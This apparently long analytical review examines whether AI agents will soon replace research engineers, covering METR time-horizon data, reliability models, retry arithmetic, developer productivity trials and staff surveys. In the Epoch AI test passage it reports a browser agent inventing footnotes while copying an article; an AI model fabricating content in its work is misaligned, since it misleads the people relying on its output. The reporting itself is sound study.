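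This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI improves only where a program can score the answer. But the index tests just part of the objection. Mazeika and colleagues checked that each brief contained enough information to finish the job. They excluded projects that required talking to a client, as well as back-end development (the server side of software), because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser. An agent that does well has therefore met a professional standard without a score to guide it, but it has not had to find out what a vague request means or become familiar with a company's code. Many of the projects also involve images, video or 3D models, so some of the rise probably reflects better handling of those files, which matters less for AI research.

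Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) describes a test closer to an ordinary job, in which an employee gave three real tasks to agents. The employee started from the observation that AI had already matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, while its effect on the economy remained small.

The first task was to rebuild the web interface for an economic model with more than 40 settings, which the employee thought would take a person several days. Claude Code produced a working site, but its economic predictions were far from the original's and some features were missing. Next, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article from survey results the employee supplied. After two rounds of feedback, with about 40 comments in total, some problems were gone but new ones had appeared, and the employee would still rather have rewritten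 the article from scratch.

The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter service Substack and to Epoch's website, which is about two hours of tedious work. Claude's browser extension struggled even to copy the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text but made up the footnotes.

The employee gave AI a 5% to 10% chance of managing each task by the end of 2026. The employee's estimates of when that chance would reach 50% ranged from late 2027 for the website to around the start of 2029 for the article.

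One person's judgments of three tasks, after less than an hour on each, are weak evidence about AI in general. The models are also old by late-2026 standards. The copying failure is weak evidence about how agents handle vague goals, since the instructions were clear and the agents had trouble operating the screen. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) put time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Claude Fable 5.2 now scores 89% on part of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, so this weakness may already be much smaller.

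The article is better evidence for the objection. No test can confirm that a piece of writing suits its readers. The agent here received the comments that METR's agents lacked, but they were not enough.

### A "weaker kind" of superhuman coder?

In an online discussion of the timelines forecast, one reader suggested that AI 2027 might be predicting a "weaker kind" of superhuman coder. If language models learn shortcuts that don't generalise, they could become extremely reliable at software tasks with clean feedback and still struggle with open-ended ones. Another reader replied that such a system would not count as a superhuman coder.

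The definition supports that reply, since it requires a superhuman coder (SC) to also handle vaguely described projects without tests. The authors therefore agree with their critics that real engineering is messier than benchmarks, but they disagree about how long AI will take to get from succeeding on benchmarks to handling real engineering. The reader who defended the definition accepted that the forecast might allow too little time for this.

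The weaker kind of coder would also speed up research less than the forecast assumes, because engineers would still have to turn each vague goal into a clearly specified task and then fix the result. This smaller speedup would further delay the superhuman coder (SC).

### Is the gap closing?

Agents are getting better at messy work, but there is no good evidence that the lag behind their benchmark scores is getting shorter. They now complete many freelance projects that almost none could complete a year earlier. Their performance on METR's messier tasks improved, but only about as fast as on its tidier ones, and the merge study was too noisy to show a trend.

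A constant lag would delay the SC without preventing it. If the sevenfold difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is typical and stays the same, agents would need about 2.8 more doublings of their time horizon to satisfy maintainers on tasks where they already pass the tests. Those doublings would take about 13 months at the 4.5-month doubling time in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, or 20 months at METR's long-run rate of 7 months. Both figures are well above Lifland's and Jurkovic's median estimates of the time needed to learn to work without feedback, while FutureSearch's median falls between the two figures. The comparison is loose, because maintainers' standards and missing feedback are different problems, and clearer instructions might remove part of the difference with little effort. Still, the comparison suggests that Lifland and Jurkovic allowed too little time.

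The lag may persist because, according to the METR note, AI companies can train models on anything a program can grade. To make a gradable benchmark that does not overstate AI's abilities, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those the companies train on, which is hard.

Kwa and colleagues found that longer tasks also tend to be messier, so as agents master tasks of one length, people are left with work that is harder to specify. The Epoch employee similarly expected that if AI learned to prepare good questions for a podcast, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. Projects that last months usually require people to work together, but METR's tasks involve no collaboration. The METR note therefore leaves open whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could do a three-year project alone or only with regular guidance from a manager.

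The critics' case is hardest to dismiss on this point. The evidence that AI improves as fast on messy work as on tidy work comes from tasks that score no more than 8 on METR's messiness scale, most of which take less than an hour. The best engineers at an AI company spend much of their time on longer and messier work, for which there is no comparable trend data.

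## How reliable must an AI be to replace research engineers?

An agent with a 50% time horizon of one month would fail at about half of the month-long projects a company gave it. It could still be useful, since engineers could keep the good results and redo the rest. But they would have to work out which results were good, and the company would still need people able to do the whole job. To replace the engineers, an AI would have to fail rarely, or recover from most of its failures without help.

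Long projects require very low error rates. Lifland and Jurkovic count a month of work as 160 hours. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour, it finishes a month-long project only 20% of the time. To finish 80% of such projects, it would have to average about 700 hours, or more than four months of work, between fatal mistakes.

### A half-life for AI agents

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord built a simple model of this effect. He assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a human would need. Its chance of success then decays exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% time horizon is the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of finishing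 a two-day task.

In this model, the horizon at any success rate *p* follows from the 50% horizon:

horizon at *p* = 50% horizon × ln(1/*p*) / ln 2

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because ln(1/0.8) is 0.223 and ln 2 is 0.693. The 90% horizon is 1/6.6 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten.

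Ord's explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing at any of them means failing the whole task. The steps need not be equal, as long as a 60-minute task carries the same risk of failure as six 10-minute tasks in a row. If the model is right, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The roughly fivefold drop that Kwa and colleagues measured between 50% and 80% reliability is steeper than the factor of 3.1 in Ord's formula. The table compares the two for three models from 2025. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are Ord's, and tdo (2025) collected the others in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts.

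| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, measured | 80% horizon, from Ord's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 44 minutes |

Ord thought the difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was within the margin of error. He changed his mind in February 2026 after Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, that lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was below 1 for every agent, and mostly around 0.6.

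If an agent's failure rate falls as it works through a task, the agent is more reliable than the original model predicts on tasks longer than its 50% horizon. It is less reliable than predicted on shorter tasks, because more of its failures come early. In the Weibull version, the fraction in Ord's formula is raised to the power 1/*k*. The next table shows the results for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

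| Success rate required | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon with a falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

METR's fivefold drop would put the 80% horizon at 8 hours, between the two curves. At 99%, nobody knows which curve to trust. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, but gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord calls horizons at that level "deeply uncertain" and adds that much useful work requires that level of reliability. METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

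### Where the horizons stand now

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), an article on METR's latest results, reports that by November 2026 leading models such as GPT-6 Astra had a 50% horizon of about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is still the usual five times the 80% horizon, GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is about one working day.

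These figures are much less precise than the ones from 2025. Cotra notes that METR's estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The tasks METR originally used to measure horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The November test includes far longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

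The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while those of some older models fell. METR bases its human completion times only on successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts would raise AI horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate.

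Even the fivefold ratio may not carry over to newer models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. All three 80% horizons in the first table fall between two and 30 minutes, where a small change in an agent's success rate can change its horizon a lot. For today's models, the 50% and 80% horizons are probably both well above that range, so the ratio between them could be smaller.

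In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizon has doubled every 204 days, about as fast as the 50% horizon, which has doubled every 207. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly. If so, a stricter reliability requirement delays AI by a fixed number of doublings. A fivefold drop in the horizon is 2.3 doublings, or about 16 months at the old pace of one doubling every seven months and about eight months at the current pace. Requiring 99% success adds about 22 months at the current pace if the failure rate is constant, and about three years if it falls as in Hamilton's fit.

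Inside AI companies, 80% horizons look much shorter than METR's trend implies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, used data from OpenAI and Google on their employees' real tasks. According to Faisal, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Naam estimates that METR's trend implies horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, for the same models. He concludes that forecasts such as AI 2027 greatly overstate what AI can do on real work.

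Part of that difference presumably comes from messiness. Another part may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam lists among the replies to the article. Suppose an agent can't do 15% of the tasks employees give it, however short they are, because the request is mistaken or something it needs is missing. To reach 80% overall, it must succeed at 94% of the rest. By Ord's original formula, its 80% horizon would then be about an eleventh of its 50% horizon on the possible tasks, instead of a third. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Naam's long horizons are also converted from ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, rather than measured directly. A factor of 33 is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much METR's tasks overstate what AI can do, though impossible tasks would have to be common to explain the whole difference.

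### Why the forecast asks for 80%

In the benchmarks-and-gaps forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic required an 80% success rate on projects that take people about a month. They chose a month because it felt right for the low end of difficult coding projects. They expected this time horizon to reach about six months by the time an AI had crossed the remaining gaps.

Their reasoning about the success rate starts below 50% because METR's time for a task is an average over only the people who succeeded at it, leaving out everyone who gave up or got it wrong. A workforce exactly as good as METR's testers would fail to match those times in more than half of its attempts. An AI with the same mix of strengths as human engineers could therefore replace them with a success rate somewhat below 50%.

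But AI's strengths are more uneven. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that if an AI of early 2025 solved 40% of tasks within a human's time and budget, giving it ten times longer would raise that only to 45% or 50%, because the remaining tasks would be beyond it. For an AI like that, they thought the required reliability might have to be above 90%. They expected a superhuman coder to be better at planning and at correcting its mistakes, so they lowered the figure to 80%, which was also convenient because METR already reported it.

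They called this choice "highly uncertain", but their simulation treats it as fixed. They justified this by saying that raising the required success rate has the same effect as raising the required horizon, which they did vary. On the two curves above, moving from 80% to 90% adds between 1.1 and 1.8 doublings, or five to eight months at the 4.5-month doubling time in their forecast. Moving to 99% adds 20 to 34 months. Their 80% range for the required horizon, from 8 to 1,000 hours, spans about 31 months at the same pace. The delay from a 90% standard fits easily within that range, but the delay from a 99% standard would take up most of it or exceed it.

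Kokotajlo has since relaxed his own requirement. His newer model forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, where a company would rather lose its software engineers than its coding AIs. He had thought this would require an 80% horizon of three years on METR's scale. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he cut that to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as he now assumes, AIs would meet the lower requirement about six months sooner. This was one of several changes that brought his forecast forward.

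If a model turns out to be more useful at work than its score suggested, that is some evidence that a shorter horizon is enough. But Kokotajlo cited no data on how often companies can tolerate failure, and his new figure is as much a judgement as the old one. AI is also still far from reaching it. A working year is 2,000 hours, about 250 times the one-day horizon estimated above, so AI would need eight more doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take almost two and a half years, unless progress accelerates as he expects.

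### What if the agent checks its work and tries again?

People often make mistakes and fix them, and agents can do the same. If an agent has a 1% chance each hour of making a mistake that would ruin the project, noticing and fixing nine out of ten of these mistakes raises its chance of finishing a 160-hour project from 20% to 85%.

Agents got better at not repeating failed actions between 2023 and 2024. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its attempts, and o1 in only 2. However, o1 gave up or handed in its work too early in 16 cases, compared with 8 for GPT-4. o1's failures came on harder tasks, so the comparison makes it look slightly worse than it should.

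An agent can also start over. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success and the agent can always recognise a correct result, four attempts succeed 93.75% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a few extra attempts may still take less time than a person would need. Best-of-K on RE-Bench comes close to meeting these conditions.

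Most engineering work has no scoring program to check results. Suppose the agent's own check accepts every correct result but also 30% of wrong ones, and the agent hands in the first result that passes. After four attempts, it has handed in correct work 76% of the time and wrong work 23% of the time. More attempts barely help, because each gives the agent another chance to accept a mistake. Its success rate cannot exceed 77%.

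Failures are not independent either. On tasks near its 50% time horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third and always failed at another third, so retrying can help only with the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on those, four attempts with a perfect check raise its overall success rate from 50% to 65%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 67%. The table shows the effect of each problem alone and of both together.

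| Four attempts, 50% average success rate | Correct work | Wrong work handed in | Nothing handed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, perfect check | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| Independent failures, check accepts 30% of wrong results | 76% | 23% | 2% |
| Failures as for GPT-5, perfect check | 65% | 0% | 35% |
| Failures as for GPT-5, check accepts 30% of wrong results | 59% | 33% | 8% |

The GPT-5 rows are probably somewhat too pessimistic. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with a 20% chance of success would fail all six about a quarter of the time. With more attempts, GPT-5 would therefore complete some of the tasks it failed every time. Trying a different model may also help, but the benefit is limited because models tend to fail at the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete.

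The table's 30% figure for the quality of the check is only an illustration. METR's study of merged code suggests that ordinary tests can be worse, since maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed. An agent that kept trying until its code passed such tests would still hand in unacceptable work about half the time. Better tests or a second AI as reviewer could lower that rate.

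A company could also divide a project into short tasks and check each one before starting the next. METR avoids long tasks that split so easily, and would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. When real projects can be split, the time horizon understates what AI can do, but somebody has to plan the division and notice when the parts don't fit together.

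### Would human engineers meet the standard?

People often fail at METR's longer tasks, those in RE-Bench and a larger set called HCAST. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. Lifland and Jurkovic put the human 50% time horizon at about 90 minutes.

People's success rates fall more slowly than AI agents' as tasks get longer. The *k* for humans in Hamilton's fit is about 0.37. If a person and an agent both have a 50% horizon of 90 minutes, the fitted curves give the person a 22% chance of success on a 12-hour task and the agent 9%, but on an 11-minute task they give the person 73% and the agent 82%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also gives a more mundane explanation: the human data mix people of different abilities. The weaker ones fail early and the stronger ones carry on, so the average failure rate falls even if each person's stays constant.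 The same could be true of an agent facing a mix of tasks it can and can't do.

Taken literally, the human curve gives a success rate of about 2% on a month-long project. Companies would get very little done if their engineers were that unreliable, so METR's human results can't describe how people perform in their own jobs. The testers were new to each project and were told to work as fast as possible. RE-Bench's pass mark is the average human score, so many people are bound to fall short. Lifland and Jurkovic add that some of the scoring is unrealistically strict.

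An employee who gets stuck can ask a colleague or take another week, and reviewers catch many of the remaining mistakes. With this kind of workplace in mind, Lifland and Jurkovic required an AI to do as good a job as all of a company's programmers combined. A company that replaces its whole team needs an AI that meets this standard, even though no single engineer working alone would meet it.

Jurkovic suggested that AI might outperform people at many coding tasks once its time horizon reached theirs, which is 90 minutes. GPT-5 passed that in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than 25 times as long. Yet in October 2026, OpenAI's agents working without human help completed only 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Replacing an engineer who knows the project and has colleagues to check the work is much harder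 than beating a newcomer's single attempt at a tidy task.

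## What do trials of AI-assisted developers show?

An AI can speed up research long before it can replace anyone, and AI 2027's forecast assumes this speedup will make the superhuman coder arrive sooner. While Lifland and Jurkovic were finishing their forecast, METR was testing whether AI made working programmers faster.

### The trial of early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the experiment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the project had 1.1 million lines of code.

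Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, usually with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

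Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts expected larger savings, with economists predicting 39% and machine learning specialists 38%. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was in judging the effect of AI.

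Earlier experiments had found large gains. In one, programmers using AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster, but this is a simple exercise that probably appears many times in AI models' training data. In another, developers with AI produced 26% more pull requests. Becker and colleagues point out that AI can raise this count without increasing the amount of work done, because developers may split the same work into smaller pieces. Becker's team avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin flip.

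The result also held up under several checks. Developers reported their own working times, but screen recordings showed a 25% slowdown, close to the 24% calculated from reported times for the same tasks. The AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, and the slowdown would have been 34% without a correction for that.

### Why did AI slow them down?

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it even when it slowed them down. They already knew the code well, and AI slowed them most on the kinds of task they knew best. The codebases were large and complex. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. It also lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why a strange-looking line had to stay so that older software would keep working.

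Whether AI saves time depends partly on how long the developer would take without it. Suppose an AI has a 40% chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, and the expert does the task by hand if it fails. Trying the AI first saves the expert 48 minutes of work on average, so it is worthwhile only if writing the instructions and checking the result take less time than that. For a newcomer who needs ten hours for the same task, the limit is four hours.

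Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. Developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer known to have more than 50 hours of experience worked faster with AI. But a second developer later told METR that they had used Cursor for over 100 hours, and AI had slowed them down. The average effect for the two was about zero.

AI may also have made the work easier without making it faster. Some developers said the work took less effort with AI, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the study.

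The trial tested experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. Because the trial had only 16 developers, the evidence for each explanation of the slowdown is much weaker than the evidence for the slowdown itself.

The result gives sceptics two reasons to doubt AI 2027. First, the scenario expects partly automated coding to speed up AI research, but an early version of it slowed developers down in this setting. Second, the trial showed that experienced users can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. AI 2027's progress multipliers are partly based on small surveys of researchers, who may be no better at judging. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for artificial general intelligence from 2031 to 2033, citing this "downlift" and corrections to the timelines model.

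### The second trial

METR began another trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) announced the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined, including some from smaller and newer projects. They submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases. METR paid them $50 an hour this time.

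| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

An uplift below 1 is a slowdown. The later results look better for AI, but both of their intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable, mostly for reasons that would make AI look less useful than it is.

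More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. These developers probably benefit most from AI, so leaving them out lowers the measured speedup. The lower pay probably led more of them to refuse.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also lowers the measured speedup.

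Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandoned the longest tasks, working without AI would look faster than it was.

Running agents in parallel made it hard to measure how long each task took. A developer may start an agent on one task and work on another until it finishes. If the developer counts the whole wait as time spent on the first task, AI-assisted work looks slower than it was. Timing tasks separately may also miss some of the benefit of running several agents at once.

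It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the results. Some developers told METR that the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and tests, differed between tasks done with and without AI, so the two sets of times may not cover equivalent work. Other developers chose different work to suit the agents, and the time they saved on it may overstate how much more valuable their output was.

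Trials may overstate the speedup from AI if developers who rely on it get worse at working without it, because the unassisted work used for comparison would then be slower. There is some evidence of such a decline. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers in which those who had AI help understood the code less well afterwards, unless they used the AI for explanations.

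METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound. It thought developers had become faster with AI since early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much faster.

### How much could the missing tasks hide?

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the blogger TFD reanalysed METR's data to see how much AI's effect varied. AI reduced the time per task by 6% overall. The reduction was 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%.

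TFD then roughly corrected for the missing data by assuming that half of the developers and half of the tasks were missing, and that AI would have helped with these about as much as it did in the most favourable cases observed. This raised the time saving to 20%, an uplift of 1.25x. TFD chose assumptions that favour large speedups and did not calculate the uncertainty of the estimates.

The correction could still be much too small if the missing tasks are unlike anything in the data. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks and submits 90 of them, which each take two hours by hand and 6% less time with AI. The other ten, like those in the developer's complaint, each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. The uplift is 1.06x on the submitted tasks but 2x across all 100.

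That figure assumes the developer would have done the ten long tasks without AI. If the tasks weren't worth 20 hours of work each, AI enabled work of modest value, and counting 18 hours saved on each task exaggerates the benefit.

### Newer studies

METR later tried a design that avoids most of these problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

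This is a larger effect than either earlier trial found, and it comes only from switching to a better model. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.2 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.2 times as fast. But the pilot used a single task, which suits AI well because a script's running time is easy to check. It is weak evidence about vaguely defined work in a large codebase.

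Much larger studies cover ordinary software companies, although they are not randomised. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive, but the firms' output of software did not rise to match. With agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

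*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes a similar pattern in data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Individual gains persisted, but review times and bugs grew several times faster. METR's two trials would not measure all of this extra work, because they included the time that developers spent revising their own code after a review but not the time that their colleagues spent reviewing it.

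### Why do people report larger speedups?

Staff at AI companies report much larger gains than the trials measured. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026 in which the average estimate of uplift was 4x. That survey is probably the 130-person Slack poll that METR mentions in its own survey report. Anthropic's surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents.

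METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They gave a median answer of 3x when asked how much faster AI made them. But when asked how much more valuable their work had become, they gave a median answer between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question's wording.

The answers differ because AI changes what people choose to do. METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift: on the tasks people did before they had AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. The first two trials measured something close to the first kind, while survey respondents may be thinking of the second. The pace of research depends on the uplift in value.

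METR's survey report gives an example of how AI can speed up work without increasing its value. A researcher spends four hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand, and does the other 36 hours of work at the usual speed. The week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI, an uplift of 3.9x. But if the website is worth no more than four hours of the researcher's usual work, AI hasn't increased the value of the week's output.

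According to METR (2026), Anthropic's staff said that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without AI. In the same study, METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer, and the ratio of this estimate to the time the person had spent ranged from 1.5 to 13.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on each person's true uplift, because the transcripts leave out everything people did without AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the rest in meetings has an overall uplift of 2.5x. The model's estimates of the time needed without AI were also usually higher than people's own estimates.

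The results may also depend on who responded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed completed its survey, and they may have been unusually interested in AI. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

In an annual survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, although the models had improved (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026).

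The trials and METR's survey allow a rough correction of the Anthropic figure. Developers in the first trial thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but the measured figure was 0.84 times, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated their speed by the same factor, their true speedup was about 2.7x. If the gap between speed and value was also as large as in METR's survey, the value of their work rose by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.8. Anthropic's staff may judge their speedup more accurately than the developers in the trial did, and their work may suit AI better, so the true figure could be higher.

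Kokotajlo's estimate is close to this range. In August 2026 he put current coding uplift at 2x, with 1.04x as "something like a lower bound". The lower figure comes from the new developers in METR's second trial. The confidence interval for that group runs from a 9% slowdown to a 15% time saving, so 1.04x is not a statistical lower bound. It is still a reasonable minimum for August 2026, because METR thought its estimate was too low and the tools had improved since.

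He also used Anthropic's surveys to estimate how fast uplift is growing, which is an input to his later forecasts. Lifland and colleagues argue that the trend will still be roughly right if staff always exaggerate by the same amount. But the exaggeration has probably grown, because better agents make more side projects quick enough to try, and those projects raise reported speed more than they raise the value of the work.

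Figures for code output have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more code for the same amount of planned work when they had AI, but took longer than they did without it. The difference in code could be due to chance, but it illustrates the risk of measuring productivity by lines of code.

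### Helping an engineer and replacing one

AI can give an engineer a large uplift without being able to replace them. If AI did half of an engineer's work instantly and the engineer did the rest at the usual speed, the uplift would be 2x. An uplift of 4x would require AI to do three quarters of the work. In both cases, part of every project would go unfinished without the engineer. Kokotajlo estimates that the automated coder, the milestone in his newer model, corresponds to an uplift of about 20x. By the same arithmetic, AI would then be doing 95% of the work.

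A small uplift isn't strong evidence that replacement is far away, either. In the earlier example of the expert with the two-hour task, if the AI succeeds 40% of the time and the expert spends an hour instructing and checking it, the task takes 132 minutes on average, 10% longer than by hand. If a later AI succeeds 95% of the time and needs only five minutes of attention, the average falls to 11 minutes. The uplift rises from 0.9x to about 11x, mostly because the AI has become reliable enough for the expert to stop supervising it closely.

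METR's 2025 result is therefore weak evidence against AI 2027's later milestones. It is better evidence against the assumption that AI was already speeding up research before those milestones, though the 2026 studies have weakened that objection too.

To replace a person, AI must still meet that person's standard, and by late 2026 the best public models often did not. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes tests of six models on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

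## Which research tasks do AI agents finish without help?

OpenAI published two reports on its own researchers in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. Both cover real research work, which benchmarks only imitate. By October, agents were completing without help nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them. But their success varied widely by type of work, and people still decided what to study.

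### The six phases of AI research

OpenAI sorted the work using the task list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). O\*NET is a US database of about 1,000 jobs and the tasks in each, which economists use to study automation. Its entries are too broad to describe AI research in much detail, so Epoch AI listed more than sixty tasks, grouped into six phases. The last column of the table shows roughly where each phase falls in AI 2027's split between choosing experiments and carrying them out.

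| Phase | What it covers | Place in AI 2027's split |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Selection |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Mostly selection |
| Build | Code and datasets | Implementation |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Implementation |
| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models, outside research | Selection |
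| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status and decisions | Neither |

Epoch AI divided a task further whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. At level 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, it needs little or no human involvement.

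Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. It also warns that future AI systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research, in which case a list based on human work would miss what matters.

### What do researchers hand over?

In September OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", meaning an AI that works under a person's direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition leaves out vague goals and independent judgement, which critics think will be hardest for AI. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

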